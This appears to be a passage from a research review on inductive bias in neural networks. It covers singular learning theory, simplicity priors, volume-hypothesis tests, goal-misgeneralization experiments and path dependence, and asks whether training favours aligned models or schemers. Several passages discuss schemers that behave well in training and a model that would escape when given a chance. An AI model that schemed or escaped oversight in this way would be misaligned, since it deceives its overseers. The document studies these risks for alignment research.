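Skalse does not count this gap against the theory, because he thinks experiments show that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Murfet thinks the gap is larger than Skalse does. Another participant called the difference much more important than many people realize, and pointed to small networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). These networks sometimes memorize the answers even though they could have learned the general rule. Skalse replied that a Bayesian sampler would also occasionally find the memorizing solution, so the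 test is whether training finds it more often, but no one in the exchange gave those frequencies.

Another difficulty is that the free energy formula becomes exact only as the amount of data, n, grows without limit. For smaller n, the terms it omits may be larger than the ones it keeps. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in networks with many weights the errors could be enormous, perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters.

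Valleys in real networks may also be only approximately flat. Consider two weights with the loss w1² + 0.000001 × w2², each restricted to between −1 and 1. The loss is zero only at w1 = w2 = 0, so the true coefficient is 1. But changing w2 affects the loss by at most one part in a million, which a learner with 10,000 examples can't detect. It behaves as if w2 were free and the coefficient were 1/2. The true coefficient describes its behavior only when it has well over a million examples. The theorem uses the true coefficient, but the lower value is more useful for predicting what a network learns from a realistic amount of data.

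Murfet considers the formula's accuracy at finite n an empirical question. He reported that it worked surprisingly well with little data in small models, but left open whether it is useful for language models.

### What alignment arguments gain

Hubinger's comparison of schemers and aligned models counts bits in a language that somebody has to choose. The learning coefficient avoids that choice, because the architecture and the training data determine its value. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a result by Lau and colleagues that the local coefficient also stays the same when the weights are rewritten in different coordinates, provided the conversion is smooth and reversible. With this measure, switching to another programming language can't reverse an argument about a few dozen bits, although changing the architecture still could.

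Hubinger's argument requires the schemer and the aligned model to have the same loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to argue that training can favor a misaligned model even when its loss is higher. They imagine training data that specify the intended behavior perfectly, so that an aligned solution (A in the earlier example) has the lowest possible loss. If a misaligned shortcut (B) has a slightly higher loss but a much lower coefficient, a Bayesian learner will favor the shortcut until it has enough data. Better labels alone would therefore not remove the danger. Compressing a trained model to run on cheaper hardware might make it worse, because compression also gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

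They argue that alignment needs a science of how data shape the internal structure of networks. Its two parts would be interpretability, for reading that structure, and "patterning", for producing it by choosing the data. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares the present situation to the early use of steam engines, when people needed scientific understanding to prevent disasters. The comparison is a reason to want such a science, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory will provide it.

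The position paper argues informally for its central premise that aligned behavior is the more complex solution. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule that ignores some of them should need fewer effective parameters. This is plausible for a crude shortcut that has a slightly higher loss. It is less clear for a schemer, which has to understand the same distinctions to behave well in training. Kirk's point about pointers applies here too, because the weights that represent human values may be equally constrained in the schemer and the aligned model.

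The coefficient might also fail to distinguish the two models because it depends only on the loss over the training distribution. Suppose certain weights affect only what a model does when it has a real opportunity to escape, and training never includes one. Changing those weights would not change the loss, so a model that would escape and a model that would not could lie in the same valley, with the same coefficient. Which one training produces would then depend on where in the valley it stops.

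The usual theorems assume independent examples from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning a model's actions affect which data it sees next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list extending the theory to this setting as a challenge. They give no learning coefficient for an honest model or a dishonest one. With a million examples and equal losses, a difference of 1 between the two coefficients would be decisive for a Bayesian learner, so estimates that shift with the sampler's settings are far too imprecise to show which model it would favor.

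## What randomly sampled networks compute

In very small networks, researchers can measure the initialization bias directly. They draw the weights at random many times and count how often the network computes each function. These frequencies estimate P(f), the probability that a random setting of the weights computes the function f. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) compared the frequencies with a measure of each function's complexity. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) then compared them with the functions that training finds. This second comparison is the evidence behind the claim that networks are "kind of Bayesian".

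### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues used networks with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits, one for each input's output, describes a network's function completely. This design can produce almost all of the 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. If every function were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly all produce different functions.

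In fact, some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the one at rank r had a probability of about

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1% of draws, and the thousandth most common accounts for one draw in 89,000. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The largest sample, of 10 billion draws, can cover only about ten of those orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

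The common functions were all simple. An earlier result about maps from inputs to outputs had led the researchers to expect this. It gives an upper limit,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. The result doesn't prove that a map is biased. It also works in only one direction, since it makes complex functions rare but allows a simple function to be rare too. Random draws typically land close to the limit, but that describes the functions that do come up. A short description of some particular model would therefore not guarantee it a large share of the weight settings.

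### Stand-ins for description length

Description length is uncomputable, so Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly use Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression, in its place. The method splits the 128-bit string into phrases, starting a new one whenever the next stretch of bits doesn't repeat something earlier. Each phrase counts as log2(128) = 7 bits, and the score is the average of a forward and a backward reading. It depends on the order of the inputs, which isn't part of the function itself.

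The researchers also tried the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, and two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the output. All the measures correlated with probability and with one another, though they gave conflicting results for some functions. For networks that classify images, the researchers used the critical sample ratio, which is the share of images that have a very similar image with a different label. In a four-layer image network, labelings of 1,000 photographs had a higher estimated probability when their critical sample ratio was lower.

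A compression measure used in place of Kolmogorov complexity can badly overestimate the complexity of a function when a short program produces random-looking output. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but a compression measure rates them nearly as complex as random digits. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore have to assume that the network doesn't mainly produce outputs of this kind.

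Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, found a closer match between a network and a complexity measure. He studied a simplified network with discrete weights and proved that its possible designs correspond one to one with logical formulas in a standard form, such as "(x1 and x3) or (x2 and not x5)". P(f), the probability that a randomly sampled network computes the function f, falls exponentially as the shortest formula for f gets longer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, strengthened this bias toward short formulas during training. These formulas have no loops, so their length is much closer to the size of a shallow circuit than to the length of a program.

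### What happens when the bias is weaker

A correlation between simplicity and frequency doesn't establish that a bias toward simple functions makes networks generalize, because some other property of networks might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues addressed this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023, later published in *Nature Communications*) by varying the strength of the bias. They replaced ReLU with tanh in ten-layer networks and drew the weights from distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. Larger weights make a tanh network chaotic, so that similar inputs can produce very different outputs, and weaken its preference for simple functions. The same change hardly affects ReLU networks.

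The researchers trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks one of them at random, with equal probability, does no better than guessing on the test half. Networks with the strong bias made far fewer test mistakes than those with the weak bias when the correct function was simple, but all of them did badly when it was very complex.

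The weak bias was still enormous by ordinary standards. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), all of them together have a probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

With a = 1, the two effects cancel, and random networks are about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The researchers found roughly this at a standard deviation of 1. If a were 0.8 (an invented figure), a single function of complexity 50 would be 2^40, or about a trillion, times as probable as a single function of complexity 100. But the functions of complexity 100 would together be 1,024 times as probable as those of complexity 50, because there are so many more of them.

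In Hubinger's count of schemers, too, many individually improbable candidates together outweigh a simpler one. Settling such a count therefore requires estimating how strongly training favors simple models, not just knowing that it does, and a modest error in that estimate can reverse the answer.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so a function with 10% errors fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. Multiplying this probability by the random networks' distribution over complexity reproduced the main trends in the trained networks, for both strengths of bias. In larger networks that classified digits and photographs, bigger initial weights again made random functions more complex and test results worse. The researchers could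 not calculate the full prediction for these larger networks.

The difference between tanh and ReLU shows that the bias depends on the activation function, the rule that each neuron applies to its input. It also seems to depend on the network's design more broadly. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), *Neural Redshift* (Teney and colleagues, 2024) reports that most random settings of a given design compute functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but need not be. Together with the finding by Teney and colleagues that ReLU suits images better than tables, this suggests that developers can change the bias by changing the design. An alignment argument would then need to establish the bias of the particular design that developers use, but nobody has sampled random networks at the scale of a modern language model.

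### Trained networks compared with random draws

All this concerns P(f) before training. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent finds fitting functions about as often as random sampling does, and derived a limit on the error rate ε,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where P(S) is the probability that a random network labels all m training examples correctly, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. They applied it to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, with the task of separating 0–4 from 5–9. For one design, the limit was 13.4% and the actual error 2.3%. The limit implies that P(S) was around 10^(−620), which is tiny, but coin flips would get all the labels right with a probability of only 10^(−3010). On photographs the limit was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, while the actual error was 32.0%.

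They also tested the assumption itself on the seven-input networks and found close agreement between training and an approximation to random sampling. But the agreement was much worse when they reduced the standard deviation of the random weights from 10 to 1. Some of their measurements also suggested that SGD might have a further bias toward good solutions.

The 2020 study by Mingard and colleagues made the comparison at a larger scale. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones, and repeated this a million times from different random starting weights. Each run used 10,000 training images and stopped as soon as the network classified them all correctly. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 test images and treated each distinct set of answers as a function, so about 10^30 functions were possible. For comparison, they drew a million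 samples from the Gaussian process for very wide networks of this kind, conditioned on the same training data.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under both SGD and random sampling. The two methods usually produced each of these functions at frequencies within a factor of ten of each other, although the average function had a probability of only 10^(−30). Functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the random samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The researchers found similar though sometimes looser agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. They concluded that most of the inductive bias is already present before training.

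With one optimizer, increasing the number of examples per step from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and a higher learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order because they are small compared with the difference between generalizing and guessing. They might still matter a great deal for alignment, where an argument may depend on which of two equally accurate models training finds.

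The agreement also broke down when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. Test error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for randomly sampled ones. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the random samples but 24.3% of the training results, so most training runs ended at functions that random sampling almost never produced.

Mingard and colleagues explain both results by the sizes of basins. If one function occupies a vastly larger volume of weight space than any other, most starting points probably lead to it, whatever path training takes. If the volumes are closer, details of the path can matter more. Random labels bring the volumes closer because no simple function fits them. On this account, SGD resembles random sampling only when the differences in volume are overwhelming, and nobody knows whether the difference in volume between an honest model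 and a schemer is that large.

Some theoretical work suggests a more general connection between SGD and Bayesian sampling, through the noise that random batches add to SGD's steps. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size eventually wanders around a minimum, and with the right settings this wandering approximates Bayesian sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that SGD would follow a known sampling process if its noise had the same strength in every direction and at every point. Real gradient noise does not meet this stricter condition. Mingard and colleagues warn that such theories may require extremely long training, whereas most of their runs stopped at the first perfect score.

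Mingard later narrowed the claim in his thesis. He found that SGD and similar methods approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation fails with feature learning, in which training changes what the inner layers represent. Arguments about schemers depend on a model learning concepts such as its trainers' objective, which presumably requires feature learning.

### Tests of the volume hypothesis

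According to the volume hypothesis, weights that generalize well take up most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to explain generalization without a special bias in SGD. The simplest test is to guess random weights until a network fits every training example, then measure how well it does on new ones.

Peleg and Hein (2024) found that networks with randomly guessed weights did worse than trained ones. They argued that earlier results differed because of the choice of starting weights and the scaling of the loss. But guessing quickly becomes impractical, and they used at most 32 training examples with two possible labels. Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used methods from molecular simulation to estimate volumes in weight space, with much more data. In many of their models, the well-fitting weights that took up the most volume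 generalized at least as well as weights found by carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they compared training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten categories. They used three network designs with between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights. Each weight could only be −1 or 1, so volume becomes a matter of counting settings. There are far too many to check one by one, so the researchers estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics:

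1. Start with some setting of the weights and note A, the number of training images it gets right, and Q, the number of test images.
2. Flip a few weights at random and find the new values, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), where g is the current estimate of how many settings produce each pair of scores.
4. Raise the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands, and repeat.

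Common pairs soon have high estimates, which push the walk toward rare ones, including those with perfect scores on the training images. The researchers gradually reduce the adjustments as the walk comes to visit all pairs about equally often. They then find the test accuracy shared by most of the settings that fit every training image. Sampling randomly from these settings would almost always give a test accuracy close to this one. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

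The table shows full-batch gradient descent's lead over random sampling in test accuracy, in percentage points. Full-batch gradient descent uses every training image at each step.

| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Digits, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Digits, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Clothing, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
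| Clothing, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

With 30 digits, the base network reached 58.7% accuracy when trained and 28.5% when sampled. With 600 digits, it reached 88.5% when trained and 75.0% when sampled. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as the amount of data grows.

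The trend has exceptions. On digits, the deeper network's lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. With small batches instead of full batches, the lead grew slightly over the same range in three of the six cases. Most of the clear narrowing happens between 30 and 300 images.

A lead can also shrink in percentage points while growing in relative terms. On digits, the trained base network made 58% as many mistakes as the sampled one with 30 images, and 46% as many with 600. The relative lead also grew for the other two designs on digits, but it shrank for all three on clothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gradient descent's advantage would vanish with more data. Pakman and colleagues also point out that their networks are of moderate size and that ordinary networks have continuous weights.

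They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation, because whether a region of weights generalizes well depends on the correct answers to new examples. Simple functions fill much of the weight space, and they generalize when the correct function is also simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this leaves unexplained why the world should suit that bias.

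For larger networks, it may be more practical to start with a trained network and estimate how likely a random draw is to land near it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) develop this approach in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They use the expected KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of output probabilities is from another, instead of training loss. They also connect the probability to description length.

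In principle, such estimates could replace guesses about whether a schemer or an honest model takes up more weight space. Researchers would first need to have a trained example of each and compare their outputs on inputs where the two behave differently.

### Which reading the samples support

The simplicity prior has the best support as a claim about networks at initialization. Random networks of several designs are many orders of magnitude more likely to compute functions that score as simple on several measures than complex ones. However, the evidence comes from small tasks, and the bias depends on the activation function and the size of the weights.

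The same experiments support the weaker form of the selection reading, in which training is less likely to return a fitting function the more complex that function is. This support holds for wide networks trained on plenty of clean data, but is much weaker for networks trained on noisy labels or few examples. The experiments count against the strong form, in which training always returns the simplest function that fits. Repeated training runs on the same digits produced hundreds of different functions, and the tanh networks with large initial weights typically learned functions more complex than the correct one.

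The capacity reading remains untested, because these networks had far more weights than their tasks required.

Even where the evidence is strong, it does not specifically support a prior over programs. A function that is easy to compress, changes little between similar inputs and has a short logical formula will often have both a short program and a small circuit. The two kinds of prior differ on functions with short programs that take a great deal of computation, and these functions tend to score as complex on the stand-in measures. The earlier comparison of time and circuit penalties depended on this difference, since program length favored the schemer and circuit size favored the honest model.

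In these experiments, two networks count as the same function if they give the same answers on the training and test images. An honest model and a schemer that behave identically on those images would therefore count as one function, and sampling could not show which was more common.

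## Training experiments: which of several fitting rules a network learns

Training experiments can test directly which of several fitting rules a network learns. Researchers choose two rules that agree on every training example, train a network until it does well, and test it on inputs where the rules disagree. Its answers on those inputs reflect the bias of the training process.

### Coins, cheese and keys

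The best-known experiment of this kind, which Hubinger describes in his talk, uses the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right end, and touching it earned the only reward, so "go to the coin" and "go right" worked equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

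An agent that simply runs right will touch some coins by accident. The researchers estimated how many by checking how often such an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen coins at the right end missed the visible coin less often than this estimate predicts, so "go right" does not fully describe what they learned.

A few counterexamples changed the outcome. When 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more such levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins generalized correctly, even though it received no information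 about reward there.

These results are consistent with a strong initial preference for "go right", because 2,000 levels on which that rule fails could outweigh a large preference. A second game in the study by Langosco and colleagues produced a more persistent bias. The agent was a mouse in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. The mouse learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, so that "go to the corner" no longer always worked. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

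"Go right" may well have a shorter program than "go to the coin", since it doesn't require recognizing a coin. But program length doesn't explain the results of another maze experiment as well. Opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. "Collect keys" and "open chests" should have programs of about the same length. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because picking them up happens more often than opening chests, an explanation based on how learning proceeds rather than on program length.

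The CoinRun agents also did not have a single goal of measurable length. Each agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward to guide the actor's training. The two shared image-processing layers. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. The researchers then made that wall permeable. An actor aiming for the place the critic rated highest would have stopped there, but the actor went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 trials. Hubinger's sum for the length of a model has a single term for the goal, and it is not clear what that term would refer to for this agent.

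### Color or shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They may have favored color because it is simpler than shape, but this result alone doesn't show that.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result with more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that shrinking each image to the size the agent received made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a smaller maze without this problem and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

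Then they replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents chose the line. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from either the red or the green grid alone. If it uses the green grid, it will recognize a green line but may overlook a red one. On a plain black background, agents split about evenly between red and green lines, though many had no strong preference. Agents' choices between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

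Much of the apparent preference for color over shape therefore came from which grid the agent used. A program that reads the red grid is as long as one that reads the green grid, so a length prior gives them equal probability. This matches the split but can't predict what any particular agent will do.

### Measures of a simple feature

Researchers who study trained networks usually don't measure simplicity by program length. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several competing definitions. A feature might be simple if a boundary with few straight pieces separates its values, if it changes slowly across the input, if a network with few parameters can learn it, or if a linear formula can compute it from the network's inner layers before training. Paren expects these measures to agree on most functions that weren't designed to separate them.

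Hermann and colleagues avoid the dispute by using the term "availability" for how easily a network can extract and use a feature. But if we judge availability by what networks learn, the claim that they learn available features is nearly true by definition. The linear formula avoids this circularity because researchers can test it on an untrained network and then check which features the network learns first.

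Sensitivity is another measure that doesn't depend on training. For a function f of n yes-or-no values, it is

I[f] = Σ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with value i flipped)), summed over i = 1, ..., n

where x is a random input. A function that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 0, and one that copies a single input value has a sensitivity of 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers favor functions with low sensitivity more strongly than LSTMs do, both with random weights and after training. (An LSTM is an older design that reads its input one step at a time.)

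Neither low sensitivity nor a short description guarantees the other. A function of 20 yes-or-no values that outputs "no" on all but 1,000 randomly chosen inputs has a sensitivity of only about 0.04, but listing the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits. The parity function, which outputs "yes" when an odd number of the 20 values are "yes", has a sensitivity of 20, the highest possible, but can be written as a one-line program.

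A preference for low sensitivity can lead a network to the wrong rule. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when three values are all 1, but each value has a 25% chance of being flipped in the training data. Even when all three values in the data are 1, the original values were all 1 only 42% of the time (0.75³). The best prediction from the noisy data is therefore "always no", which is simpler than the correct rule. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that transformers usually failed to recover randomly chosen functions from noisy inputs like these, though their accuracy on other noisy inputs was close to the best possible.

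In such cases the simpler rule fits the noisy data better, so it already has a lower loss. Peters and colleagues therefore also constructed cases in which a wrong rule fit noisy data about as well as the correct one, and the transformers still learned the wrong rule. Adding a sensitivity term to the loss let them move away from it.

This bias is harder to measure in large networks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They point out that a sensitivity measure can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs, so they use the ratio of a model's response to gradual changes across an image to its response to fine detail. When they made the neurons' response curves smoother in one CLIP model, which should strengthen its bias toward simple functions,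 this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an earlier sensitivity measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. Models with a stronger bias did better on unfamiliar kinds of images but worse on images altered to cause errors.

### Parity: a short rule that is hard to learn

Earlier theoretical work explained why gradient descent has difficulty learning parity, and Paren measured how much. Each input was a string of d bits, and the label was the parity of a hidden half of them. Paren trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). MLPs are plain networks in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

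A program for this rule needs only a fixed amount of code for counting and a specification of the hidden half. For 18 bits there are 48,620 possible halves, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. The rule also runs quickly and has a small circuit, because 32 NAND gates can compute the parity of nine bits. All three kinds of prior over programs and circuits should therefore favor it strongly.

The networks behaved as these priors predict in one respect. With 8,000 training examples, both designs reliably learned the rule for 16-bit strings and got new strings right, although they had seen at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. A huge number of other functions fit those examples equally well.

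For 18 bits, however, a transformer trained on 2,400 examples got 99.3% of them right but only 53.7% of new strings, where guessing gives 50%. It had mostly memorized the answers. A table of 2,400 arbitrary yes-or-no answers takes 2,400 bits, so a length prior would favor the parity rule over the table by more than 2,000 bits. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, the transformer couldn't fit even the training data, scoring 50.6%. When Paren allowed ten times as many steps, it learned the rule perfectly from the same examples.

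Small differences in description length also went with large differences in difficulty. After 10,000 training steps, each on 256 new random strings, the transformer had learned the rules for strings of up to 10 bits but not for strings of 12 bits or more. Specifying the hidden half takes about 8 bits for the 10-bit rule and 10 for the 12-bit rule, so under a length prior the 12-bit rule should be only about a quarter as probable as the 10-bit rule.

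These failures happened under particular training budgets, so they don't show that the networks could never learn the rules. MLPs did better than transformers on long strings but coped less well with wrong labels. Paren warns against treating this as a fair comparison, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

Other experiments combined competing parity rules. In one, five short rules each matched the label 60% of the time, and one longer rule always matched it. With 8,000 examples, networks of both designs fitted about 99.9% of the training data. But when the short rules used 4 or 6 bits each, the networks struggled to use the perfect rule once it reached 10 bits. They presumably relied on the short rules plus memorization instead, even though a program for the perfect rule alone would have been far shorter.

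Something similar happens in networks that produce text. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial languages in which every string obeys two rules. In one language, each string must have equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's must come first. The researchers gave the network the start of a string that already broke the second rule, such as "bbaab", and checked whether it would still obey the first, here by adding one more a. They proposed an ideal learner, based on Solomonoff's prior, that continues the string according to the simplest theories that fit its training data.

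Transformers did well on this language and on others that require matching or nesting. They did worst on languages that linguists class as the simplest, which required an even number of a's. In one of these, only 44.5% of the transformers' completions of rule-breaking strings followed the even-count rule, compared with 86.2% for LSTMs and 50% by chance. The two designs had almost the same test loss, 0.277 and 0.276. An even count is a parity rule, so this is another short program that is hard for a transformer to learn.

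### When a shortcut gives way to a better rule

Two rules often fit the training data almost equally well instead of exactly equally. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which one a network will learn by treating training as compression. A learner has to describe both its rule and the labels that the rule doesn't fully determine. With N examples, the expected total is

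total bits = L(rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

Here L is the length of the rule. As in the free energy formula, the simpler rule has the advantage while data are scarce. The learner should switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex rule when N exceeds

N* = (L of the complex rule − L of the shortcut) / (bits saved per label)

The researchers tested this by training a network to classify colored pictures of handwritten digits by whether the digit was at least 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, while its color matched the answer 75% of the time. Predicting from color alone leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If the rule for shape were 810 bits longer than the rule for color (an invented figure), the network should switch from color to shape at about 1,000 examples.

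In a second version, more data made networks stop using the intended rule. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could correctly predict at most 85% of them. One column of pixels in each picture contained one of 100 patterns, which indicated whether red meant "at least 5" or "below 5" in that picture. A network that memorized all the patterns could combine them with the color to predict every label, including the flipped ones. Networks with a moderate amount of data relied mainly on shape. With more data, they switched to the patterns, which would be useless on pictures from other sources.

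The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across many versions of the task. However, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, while the formula predicts a sudden switch. The test also used small networks and features that the researchers could separate cleanly.

To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the feature. Length in this theory therefore depends on how many examples a network needs to learn a rule, not on the length of a program. By this measure, a parity rule over 18 bits would be very long for a transformer. Measurements of each feature in isolation predicted which one networks would favor when several were available. This is a substantial result, and it supports the claim that networks first learn the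 rules that are quick to learn in isolation, but it doesn't connect networks to Solomonoff's prior.

The formula still helps with the alignment arguments. If a schemer and an honest model have the same loss, N* is infinite, so which one the network learns depends only on L. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", labeling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage that would grow with the amount of data, even if the direct translator were easier to learn. Marty and colleagues also suggest that earlier training lowers L for rules that use what a network has already learned, which would support Kirk's point about pointers.

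### Path dependence

Every prediction so far treats L or the prior as fixed before training. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger ask how much the outcome depends on the path training takes. If path dependence is low, runs with different random seeds or data orders produce similar models. We can then reason from a prior and an update and ignore the details of training. Laboratories with slightly different methods should also get similar results, but intervening early in training would do little to change the final model.

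If path dependence is high, what a network learns first affects what it learns later. An early feature may work well enough that no better one develops, or it may remove the loss gradient that would have produced the alternative. Hubinger's other argument for schemers assumes high path dependence. In that argument, a model with imperfect goals comes to understand how training works before training has corrected those goals. Whether it becomes a schemer then depends on the order of these two events, which comparing the lengths of the finished models would not reveal.

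The classic evidence that training runs can differ comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial random weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

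The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences that share the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a copy that only checks whether the words match will wrongly label the second as implied by the first. Accuracy on pairs with the subject and object swapped like this ranged from 0% to 66%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that used sentence structure and those that mostly matched words lay in separate basins of the loss.

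Later studies also found large differences between seeds. In the study by Mészáros and colleagues, the transformers that did badly on even counts varied widely in how often they obeyed the rule. The standard deviation over five seeds was 46 percentage points, which is possible only if some runs almost always obeyed it and others almost never did. In the maze experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable of navigating the maze.

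Such variation limits how steep any fixed prior can be. If training returns each rule with a probability proportional to 2^(−length), a rule that is 9,000 bits longer than its rival should never appear. A rule that appears once in 100 runs can be only about 7 bits longer than one that appears in all the others, and a rule that appears once in 512 runs can be only about 9 bits longer. When both rules are common, either they have almost the same length or length doesn't determine how often training finds them. Almost equal length is plausible for the red and green grids but less so for BERT, where one rule only compares words and the other depends on who did what to whom, although pretraining had probably already taught BERT much of the second rule.

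A prior that allows both outcomes can at best give odds on whether one particular model is a schemer. Researchers can measure such odds by repeating the training when a run takes 40 minutes, as it did for the small mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider repeated training infeasible for frontier models. They warn that an explanation of one trained model's behavior may not hold after retraining with a different seed.

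Random draws from a fixed distribution vary, so variation between seeds does not by itself prove that the training path matters. When Mingard and colleagues trained a network on the same digits a million times, they got hundreds of different functions, but random sampling produced the common ones at similar rates. To show path dependence, researchers have to change the path and see whether the result changes. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract, describes an attempt to do this on three simple tasks, making some networks improve steadily and others learn only after a long period of overtraining. It reports that the two groups came to use the same features but encoded them differently.

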